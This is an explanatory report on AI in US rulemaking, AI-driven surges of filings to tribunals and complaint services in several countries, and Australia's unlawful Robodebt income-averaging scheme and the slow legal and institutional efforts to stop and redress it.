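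This objection is stronger when a model selects evidence than when it drafts arguments. If Gemini drafts an argument that a new brake standard will save 50 lives a year, an official can check the evidence before adopting the argument, so it hardly matters how Gemini arrived at it. If a model chooses which 30 of 300 studies the official reads, the reasons for that selection may affect the rule, and the official can't discover them by checking the draft.

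Aida also argues for having people write because someone who has to defend a rule on paper may notice that the defence doesn't work, and an employee told to reject a comment may start to think the commenter has a point. A model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" would be much less likely to object. Some scholars think agencies are already too attached to their proposals by this stage to change their minds, in which case AI would make less difference. Aida doubts that this is always true, because final rules have differed enough from proposals that courts have needed a test for when the public must get another chance to comment.

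The law is clearer about comments. Senior officials may rely on staff summaries, but a federal appeals court in Washington has said that relying on "severely skewed" ones may violate the duty to consider what people wrote. If judges apply that standard to AI, an agency could use a model's summary as long as it was reasonably accurate. It is less clear how much a person would still have to read. Ascher and Lewis doubt that the 0.01 seconds of review per comment in DOGE's plan would be enough.

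### The first ruling, and what courts can see

No court appears to have ruled yet on a regulation that AI helped to write. The closest case concerns grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. DOGE staff had put descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre on the ground that the event had affected Black civil rights, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026).

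In May 2026, the judge in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them (McMahon, 2026). The government had argued that ChatGPT's answers merely provided context. McMahon held that they were "the Government's own", because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. The ruling did not depend on whether the reasons were good enough, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat AI-drafted rules. But it suggests that agencies will have trouble blaming a model for bad reasons they adopted.

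The prompts came out in the lawsuit and were important evidence of what the government was trying to do. A court reviewing a challenged rule normally looks only at the record the agency compiled, which might leave the prompts out. The lists of AI uses that federal agencies must publish don't fill this gap, because they describe the tools but not the rules that staff used them on.

Aida therefore proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI in notice and comment, and perhaps which models and prompts they use. A court would also benefit from seeing the model's summaries, the results of any accuracy tests and the changes staff made. It could then tell whether an agency used AI to find the best objections or to dismiss them.

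In October 2025 the advocacy group Student Defense sued the Department of Education for records showing whether and how it uses AI to analyse comments (Student Defense, 2025). It sued again after the department failed to answer five more requests, two of them about rulemaking (Student Defense, 2026). According to Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, HUD withheld records about DOGE's use of AI by claiming a nonexistent legal privilege for AI.

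## When applicants and reviewers both use AI: rising volumes

AI has made it easier to write public comments, and people also use it for benefit claims, complaints about banks, objections to tax valuations and requests for official records. An agency can group identical comments and answer them together, but it usually has to open a file and send a separate reply for each claim or complaint. Some agencies use AI to keep up, so one model may write a complaint and another summarise it before any official reads it.

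### Why cheaper filing strains a public service

Most public services have never had to deal with everyone entitled to use them. Many people don't bother to apply because they would have to find the right office, understand the rules, fill in forms and put up with delays. Agencies plan for this lower demand. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past.

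A chatbot removes much of that effort. Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer £60. The customer wouldn't spend an evening writing a complaint, but does complain when a chatbot cuts the work to ten minutes. The official who receives the complaint still has to read it, get the bank's side and reach a decision, which takes as long as before.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan define "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. The term covers surges caused by ordinary chatbots as well as by agents that act on their own. Similar surges happened before AI. For instance, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services.

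More requests and longer requests are different problems. Limiting each person to one complaint per month would reduce the number of complaints but would not help with a 200-page complaint.

### A search for flooding in 12 countries

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan looked for flooding in 12 countries, including the United States, Brazil, Japan and Estonia. They divided government services into 13 areas, such as health, tax and immigration, and had a language model with web search suggest services that AI might be straining in each area. This produced 2,288 candidates. Models then gathered evidence on most of them, and a person checked every case before it entered the final dataset.

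To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a statement by officials or another credible source that AI was involved. Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The third criterion excluded the most candidates, so the 84 cases don't show how common flooding is. AI-written requests could be overwhelming a service that was excluded only because nobody had said so publicly.

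Requests became more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%), with both changes in 42. In the other 34 cases where requests became more complex, an agency that only counted them might not have noticed any change. In 87% of cases, people used language models to write text with little effort and did the rest of the filing by hand. The search found no clear sign of AI agents working through government websites on their own, though these would be hard to detect because a short form, unlike a long legal argument in a chatbot's style, looks the same whoever filled it in.

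Some of the most serious cases come from Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits. Several of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. Others involve objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. In all of these cases, a filing can win money or force officials to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of the process used to deter many people. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan expect tax offices and courts to be most at risk for the same reasons.

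The study can't show that AI caused any of these surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over several years, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Changes in policy or the economy may explain part of the increases. Still, AI probably plays some part, because otherwise officials in many countries and services would have independently made the same mistake of attributing the surges to it. The study rates the strain so far as moderate. It found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but less disruption than some earlier surges caused, such as mass comment campaigns.

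### Five bodies and their own figures

Australia's workplace tribunal makes the firmest claim that AI is raising volumes. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,075 applications in the year to June 2025, a record at the time, and almost as many (44,039) in the first ten months of the following year. Its president expected the total workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. In *President's statement*, Hatcher (2026) says he thinks AI is the principal cause because dismissal claims stopped rising and falling with the labour market at about the time chatbots became popular, and because AI-generated language is now widespread in applications. He told barristers that this explanation was "the only reasonable inference", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

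The timing fits and the president may well be right, but the Commission's own research doesn't settle how much of the rise AI explains, and it gives some reason for caution. Human Resources Director's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that about 40% of the 408 applicants the Commission surveyed said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case. If cases have risen by 70%, then 70 of every 170, or 41%, are additional. For AI to explain all of these additional cases, practically all the applicants who used it would have to be people who would not otherwise have filed. For AI to explain most of them, just over half would. Some applicants may have hidden their use of AI, since tribunal members reported signs of it in 50% to 75% of their cases, though sometimes the employer had used it.

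The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before (European Ombudsman, 2026). The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest it to people who want help with the EU administration. The number of inquiries it opened rose much less, from 415 to 492. That is about 6 extra inquiries for every 100 extra complaints, compared with 18 inquiries for every 100 complaints in 2024. The office may not have had the staff to open more, and chatbots may also be sending it people it can't help. It has recruited an AI officer and set up a taskforce, partly to reduce complaints outside its mandate, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026).

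Misdirected complaints are a bigger problem for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The complaints it received rose from 555 to 2,725 in a year, an increase it linked to AI tools. The surge concerned companies, national authorities and international organisations, and most of the complaints were inadmissible (Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*).

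The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reports by far the largest numbers, but their link to AI is weaker. Complaints nearly tripled before ChatGPT existed, from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). They reached 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Most are about credit reports, the records lenders use to judge borrowers. The bureau names AI as one of several causes. Others include credit repair companies, which offer to get bad entries removed from these records, and people who give credit advice on social media. The bureau doesn't estimate how much of the growth is due to AI.

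Despite a 19-fold increase in complaints over six years, the bureau sent out 97% of those it forwarded to companies within a day, because the companies have to investigate and reply. A tribunal can't pass its cases on, which is one reason a much smaller increase put the Fair Work Commission under so much strain.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, reports longer submissions but does not claim that AI has increased the number of complaints. In its evidence to the Mills Review, it estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). Some professional representatives have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple inaccuracies. Heavy use of AI in some types of case has also made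 people less willing to compromise, so more of them ask an ombudsman for a final decision. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, adds that financial firms also receive AI-assisted complaints, but that this is "not yet a major operational issue".

### Many of the new claims are legitimate

A surge in filings may mean that people are abusing a service, or that people who always had a good case are now making it. In 2025, companies closed about 2.1 million of the credit reporting complaints the CFPB sent them, or 40%, by giving some relief other than money, such as correcting a record. Some of these complaints may not have been justified, because a company might delete a disputed entry to avoid the cost of checking it. But people told the bureau that they had lost jobs and flats because of errors in their records, and the National Consumer Law Center,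 an advocacy group, says that the number of complaints reflects genuine problems (PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*).

There is also evidence of abuse, but its extent is hard to measure. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the bureau because they suspected the consumer of fraud. A single credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of these. It may receive far more fraudulent complaints than its rivals, or it may be much quicker to suspect fraud.

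Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) reports that the Fair Work Commission's research found AI improves access to justice but also encourages people whose cases have weak evidence or rest on a misunderstanding of the law. McNamara's *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (2026) reports that one worker without a lawyer had a landmark success at the Commission with AI's help. Harris thinks AI can significantly help vulnerable people and those with neurodevelopmental conditions, who may struggle to describe what happened to them.

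Schmitz, Hammond and Chan found no evidence that claimants in the German social courts have become more likely to win. If claimants are as likely to win as before, the rise in claims means that more people are getting benefits that an office had wrongly refused them.

Complaints also show a regulator which firms to look at. Turning away legitimate complaints saves time, but the regulator may then find out about a problem much later.

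### How a backlog grows

Even a fairly small change can be hard to absorb. A hypothetical agency receives 1,000 cases a month and can close all of them. AI then raises filings by 30%, to 1,300. Cases also take 20% longer on average, because staff have to read more pages and check whether the laws cited in them exist. The same staff can now close only about 833 cases a month (1,000 ÷ 1.2).

The backlog grows by the difference, about 467 cases a month. After a year it contains 5,600 cases, which would take nearly seven months to clear even if nobody filed anything else. To keep up, the agency would have to close 56% more cases each month, 1,300 instead of 833. The increase is more than 30% plus 20% because the extra cases also take longer.

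Real agencies may be losing capacity at the same time. The Fair Work Commission must cut its budget by about 11%, while its workload is 75% higher than three years earlier, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). If its budget had otherwise stayed the same over those three years, it would have to do almost twice as much work per dollar.

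### Who loses under each response

The agency in the example could charge a fee, check people's identities, redesign its form or use AI to sort and summarise cases. The table lists an invented but reasonable effect for each response.

| Response | Assumed effect | Filings a month | Cases closed a month | Backlog growth | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,300 | 833 | 467 | Everyone who is waiting |
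| Fee | Deters 300 filings | 1,000 | 833 | 167 | People with little money or small claims |
| Identity check | Removes 130 duplicates and filings under false names | 1,170 | 833 | 337 | People without documents or who rely on a helper |
| Redesigned form | Returns time per case to its old level | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 | People with unusual cases or no internet |
| AI triage | Cuts time per case by a quarter | 1,300 | 1,111 | 189 | People whose cases the model misreads |

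No single response is enough. Even a fee that deters as many filings as AI added would leave the backlog growing, because the remaining cases still take longer. The redesigned form and AI triage together would let staff close 1,333 cases a month, enough to keep up with filings without turning anyone away. The fee and the redesigned form together would also stop the backlog from growing, with 1,000 cases filed and 1,000 closed each month, but the fee would deter 300 people a month from filing.

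An agency can introduce a *fee* quickly, and similar barriers have worked in earlier surges. But a fee deters people according to what they can afford, regardless of whether they are right. Someone with a good claim for £60 will drop it if filing costs £50, while a company seeking thousands will pay. Many jurisdictions also prohibit fees for welfare applications. Governments had added some kind of barrier in 14 of the 84 cases in the flooding study. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses. The Dutch government took a more targeted approach and stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request. Householders could still object to a valuation, but intermediaries made less profit from objecting on their behalf.

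*Identity checks* deal with duplicates and impersonation, such as the letters that people named in the CiviClick campaign said they had never sent. The checks don't stop a real person from filing a long or weak claim. The CFPB strengthened its identity protections in June 2026 and now reminds people to dispute an error with the credit reporting agency before complaining to the bureau. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints it sent to companies in 2025, people said they had already raised the problem with the company. The bureau has also proposed cutting its complaints team by 40% from its early 2025 size, and some consumer advocates think it is discouraging complaints, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

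A *redesigned form* replaces long free text with specific questions, which makes cases quicker to read and leaves less room for long chatbot-written answers. It can also help honest applicants by showing them which facts matter. But its designers have to anticipate those facts, and someone whose problem fits none of the options may give up or pick the wrong one. Large redesigns can take years. The Fair Work Commission started with a smaller step, moving dismissal applications online and planning to remove the paper forms, with exceptions for people who need them. In May 2026, about 73% of these applications already came through its website, and the Commission wanted to raise that to close to 99%.

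*AI triage* was the most common of these responses in the flooding study. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 cases, mostly to handle one step, such as sorting public comments by sentiment or detecting fake medical certificates. Triage doesn't discourage people from filing, so its harms are less visible. If the agency's model wrongly marked 3% of the 1,300 cases as outside the agency's remit, 39 people a month would be rejected by mistake. Some would appeal, which would use up part of the time saved, and others would assume the agency was right.

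The Fair Work Commission uses AI in the initial assessment of collective pay agreements, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, and rules out generative AI for its decisions. Using AI on agreements doesn't directly speed up dismissal cases, but it may free staff to work on them.

### Does it become an arms race?

An agency might lose some of the time it saves with AI, because faster answers make filing more attractive and more people file. The agency then needs more AI, which attracts more filings. Whether this cycle levels off depends on how many new filings each increase in capacity attracts.

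Suppose the agency in the example expands enough to close 467 more cases a month, and every 100 extra cases it can close attract 30 new filings. The expansion then attracts another 140 filings a month. Expanding to deal with those attracts 42 more, then about 13, and further increases soon become negligible. The agency's caseload levels off at about 1,500 a month, above the 1,300 it planned for. If every 100 extra cases attracted 100 or more new filings, it would never catch up.

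Filing volumes should level off at many services, because people can file only so often. A worker can contest a dismissal only after losing a job, and most people file one tax return a year. Quick rejections may also discourage weak claims. Volumes are more likely to keep rising where people can file repeatedly for free and a single success is valuable, as with disputes over entries in a credit report. An intermediary paid a share of each award might then file thousands of weak claims, hoping that a few succeed.

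The closest thing to a documented arms race involves credit reporting companies, which used software that rejected batches of complaints containing the same phrases. By January 2023, according to Mondaq, the CFPB was saying that these companies needed to work out how to respond to consumers who drafted complaints with tools like ChatGPT. A chatbot can get past such a filter by varying the wording, as it can with the software that groups public comments. If the companies switched to a model that compares meaning, it might reject complaints from different people who have the same problem.

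At the Fair Work Commission, employers increasingly use AI to answer claims that workers prepared with it. In Brazil, people have sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and the government has improved its tools for detecting them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan did not measure whether any government's response worked. Both sides use AI in these two examples, but neither example shows that a reviewer's AI led to more filings. An agency could test for this effect by introducing AI triage in randomly chosen regional offices first, then comparing the number of people who file there with the number at other offices over the following months.

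The exchange could also get worse without any increase in the number of submissions. If AI summarises every submission, representatives have less reason to keep them short, and officials have more reason to rely on the summaries. A false claim on page 140 may then go unnoticed and affect the decision, particularly if the models that wrote and summarised the submission make the same errors.

AI could also reduce filings if it told people when they had no case, but Hatcher warns that it often gives them unrealistic hopes. The Fair Work Commission's research found that applicants who accept whatever a chatbot says are more likely to bring weak claims than those who check its answers and ask it to argue against them. The Commission has therefore published advice on using AI well alongside its new rules, which are set out in *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). Since 20 October 2026, anyone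 who prepares a document with generative AI has had to disclose how they used it and check that the contents are correct, and witnesses must confirm that a statement reflects their own knowledge and words. If a document breaks the rules, the Commission can give it less weight or dismiss the case. It is too early to tell whether the rules and advice have reduced the number of weak claims.

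## Australia's Robodebt scheme and how it was stopped

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded A$1.76 billion from 443,000 people who had received welfare benefits, and it collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Money magazine's *Court approves $1.7 billion settlement for robodebt victims*. It had no legal right to do so. The scheme, known as Robodebt, applied a fixed rule automatically and used no machine learning. Officials had pointed out what was wrong with the rule before the first letter was sent.

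Robodebt involved two departments. The Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and collected debts. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, revealed much of what their officials knew. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the commission's findings chapter by chapter.

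### A year's pay divided by 26

Under Australian law, benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, so someone can be entitled to nothing while working and to a full payment two weeks later. The tax office's figures, which came from employers, covered a whole year. When they showed more income than a person had reported to Centrelink, DHS divided the year's pay by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. This is called income averaging.

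Suppose a cleaner earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13. At rates invented for this example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. The cleaner truthfully reports no income in those fortnights.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
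| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$175 |

The cleaner owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. A second cleaner who claimed the benefit during the 13 working fortnights and hid the wages would owe A$7,800, but averaging would also produce a debt of A$5,525. The result is the same in both cases because the annual figure doesn't show when the money came in.

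Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. In 2014, before the scheme began, DHS's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand.

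The department had rarely used averaging before, and usually when the person agreed and other evidence suggested a regular income. Data matching is not in itself the problem, since the US tax authority, for instance, uses it to check a yearly tax against yearly figures.

### How the burden of proof moved

A creditor normally has to prove a debt, but under Robodebt, people received a letter about the mismatch and had to show that the average was wrong. If they didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, DHS could use the average. According to a library summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who got a letter in 2017 might therefore have needed payslips from six years earlier. DHS had the power to obtain pay records from employers, but an internal paper in 2014 promoted averaging as a way to spare third parties the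 work of supplying them.

In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget plan had assumed. Some may have moved, been ill or not understood the letter, none of which is evidence of a debt.

Staff used to review mismatches before the department acted on them. An officer checking the cleaner's file might have noticed that the job ended in December, or called the employer. But DHS wanted to clear 860,000 mismatches, too many for staff to check individually. Staff began using averaging on a much larger scale in July 2015, and an online system took over much of the work a year later. The same mistake could then affect hundreds of thousands of people. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*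 (2026).

Early in 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister responsible for DHS, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before the system could average someone's income. But staff still applied the same rule, and over the next three financial years, between 52% and 66% of debts involved averaging.

The department's defence of its accuracy was also circular. It said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, which critics took to mean a 20% error rate. But the 80% included debts that existed only because of averaging, so the real error rate could have been much higher.

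The scheme failed even to save money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up.

### Legal advice that ministers never saw

In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that debts calculated from annual averages "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 DSS told the Department of Human Services (DHS) that the law would have to change first. DHS responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its description of the plan, but it kept the averaging. On 25 March 2015 a Cabinet committee received the proposal, stating that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

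The legal advice was correct, but the officials who wanted the savings did not have to show it to the ministers who approved them. The budget rules did not require proposals to include legal advice, and DSS usually shared its advice only when asked. The Royal Commission thought that attaching the advice might have led someone to ask what had changed since DSS objected.

Later legal advice did not stop the scheme either. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that questioned the use of averaging. DSS paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and more than a year later DHS was still raising debts.

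### An ombudsman who trusted the departments

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, began to examine Robodebt in January 2017, including whether it was lawful. DSS officials who knew about the 2014 advice did not mention it at their first meeting with the Ombudsman's office. They then obtained a new opinion from one of the same lawyers, who now said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

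When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, DSS sent only the new opinion. It supplied the older one on 1 March, after the office had learned from a DHS document that the law might need to change. DSS falsely said that DHS had adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns.

The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 did not examine whether the scheme was legal. It gave substantial weight to an assurance that the scheme followed the law from the head of the Department of Social Services, who had not checked whether it did. The departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman's office was misled, but by March it also had two contradictory opinions. The Royal Commission criticised it for neither seeking its own legal advice nor using its powers to compel answers.

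The Ombudsman's office had a second chance to address the scheme's legality in 2019, when it drafted a follow-up report with a section on the subject. On 8 March the head of DHS wrote that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain" and argued that the section could prejudice a court case. The Ombudsman removed the section. Later that month government lawyers told DHS that the person suing had a good chance of winning, but DHS did not correct its earlier statement.

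### Tribunal rulings without a public precedent

People could contest a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He told DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. Other rulings against averaging followed.

DHS did not appeal against Carney's ruling, and its lawyers saw no grounds for an appeal, but it kept using averaging. Rulings at the tribunal's first tier were not published, and each one helped only the person who had brought the case. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the dispute public. DSS dropped an appeal against a later ruling, from May 2018. According to internal advice, that appeal would have brought the question of legality into the open. DHS also did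 not tell tribunal members hearing other cases about the rulings it had lost and accepted.

This meant that losing an appeal had little effect on the scheme. If 1% of the 443,000 people had appealed and all had won, the government would have cancelled 4,430 debts and could have kept pursuing the other 438,570. The rulings were legally sound, but they could not stop the scheme while the department was free to treat each as an isolated case.

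Carney eventually had some influence through an article he published in April 2018. It strengthened the doubts of Kristin Lumley, a DSS official, who pressed for the outside advice that Clayton Utz drafted.

### Two cases in the Federal Court

On 4 February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated it five days later. If a department withdraws a challenged decision, the court may have nothing left to rule on, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling. In June, Deanna Amato filed a second case.

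Unlike the tribunal's rulings, a Federal Court judgment would be public and hard to confine to one person. The government therefore had to ask its lawyers whether it could win. In draft advice of 27 March, the Australian Government Solicitor said that Masterton had good prospects and recommended a senior opinion. DHS took about five months to request one from the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer. In an opinion received on 24 September, he concluded that averages alone could not establish a debt. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

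The opinion took five weeks to reach the responsible minister, Stuart Robert. Three weeks later, on 19 November 2019, he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Later that month the government agreed to court orders accepting that Amato's debt was invalid. These were consent orders, agreed between the parties, so the judge did not have to decide a contested case. But they were public, and the government could no longer say that its method was lawful.

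### Four corrections, four timetables

Stopping Robodebt, returning the money, finding out who was responsible and changing the rules all took different amounts of time. Times in the table run from 1 July 2015, when large-scale averaging began.

| Correction | When it happened | Time taken | Still unfinished in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme stopped | Averaging alone: November 2019. Whole scheme: June 2020 | 4 years 4 months; 5 years | Nothing |
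| Money returned | Refunds announced: 2020. Interest approved: June 2021. Further compensation approved: June 2026 | About 5, 6 and 11 years | Dispute over the litigation funder's payout |
| Responsibility found | Royal Commission: July 2023. Anti-corruption findings: March 2026 | 8 years; 10 years 8 months | No referral for criminal charges |
| Rules changed | No general law on automated decisions yet | More than 11 years | The main legal reform |

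In 2020 the government promised to refund about A$751 million and cancelled the remaining debts. By then it had admitted in a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people) that it had no proper legal basis for the debts, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. The lawsuit, which began on the day averaging stopped, sought compensation for stress and stigma as well as financial loss, but the settlement that the court approved in June 2021 covered only interest. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* puts its value at A$112 million, including legal costs. Shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would be A$294 each before deducting legal costs.

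The Royal Commission's evidence later allowed the claimants to seek much more by arguing misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia set aside the old settlement and approved the new one (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). SBS News put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion (*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

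About 125,000 people are due compensation that would average A$3,800 each before any deductions, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September 2026 Parliament exempted the payments from income tests, so that compensation for a false welfare debt would not reduce anyone's current benefit. The month before, the company that funded the lawsuit had gone to the appeals court over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

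Refunds could not undo all the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. The commission knew of another such death and was confident there had been more.

The judge who approved the 2021 settlement criticised ministers and senior officials for poor oversight. The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022, went further and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It named individuals in its public report and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first declined to investigate, according to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*.

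The NACC eventually did, and on 11 March 2026 it found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, according to a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). The NACC referred neither of them for criminal charges.

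The two inquiries differ over Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of advice that the law had to change and did not ask why the final proposal said otherwise. The NACC cleared him of corruption and blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that this clears him of misleading Cabinet. The NACC's finding on corruption does not by itself settle whether he should have asked about the proposal, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

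### The law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. Several were meant to fix checks that had failed, for example by having important first-tier tribunal rulings published and requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. Two concerned automation. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which agencies would tell people when decisions are automated, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules used. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, which could have checked Robodebt's averaging formula without waiting for a lawsuit.

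The departments have made some changes themselves. For example, the head of DSS now receives monthly reports on litigation and learns when a tribunal has criticised a decision. Changes to the general law have been slower. The government consulted the public on automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary in August 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it again announced that it would develop a framework to regulate federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

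On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to assess the risks of automation and explain automated decisions to the people affected. It would let officials override those decisions and would generally bar agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. The government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own plan, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a news article on Chaney's website.

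In the meantime, narrower rules apply. The office that drafts federal laws says a computer system needs express authority from Parliament to make a decision under legislation (OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026)). This requirement might not have prevented Robodebt, because Parliament can authorise a computer to make a decision without anyone noticing that its formula is wrong. Privacy law will also require more openness about automated decisions, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes the reform as less strict than the European Union's rules.

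Automation has continued to spread while the framework is unfinished. A tool that assesses older people's care needs had drawn 834 requests for internal review since its introduction in November 2025, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate passed a bill clarifying that the tool must support, not replace, assessors' professional judgement, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026.

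### The payments that a computer cancelled

The Targeted Compliance Framework, a separate system introduced in 2018, was an early test of whether agencies had learned from Robodebt. It tracks whether unemployed people attend appointments and look for work, and it can suspend or cancel their benefits if they don't. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that a person had to consider a recipient's circumstances before cancelling a payment, as AAP News' *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically.

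Australia's automated welfare compliance system cancelled welfare payments 964 times between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found these cancellations unlawful. The employment department and Services Australia had not ensured that their system followed a new law, and had taken too long to act on advice that the decisions were unlawful. The welfare advocacy group ACOSS said in *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025) that a planned set of digital protections was also three years late.

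The mistake was much smaller than Robodebt, and the agencies dealt with it more openly. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reported that the head of the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024 and that the department's staff briefed the Ombudsman about them that November. After an investigation of some months, the Ombudsman ruled on whether the system was legal, whereas the office's reports had left out the legality of Robodebt for almost three years.

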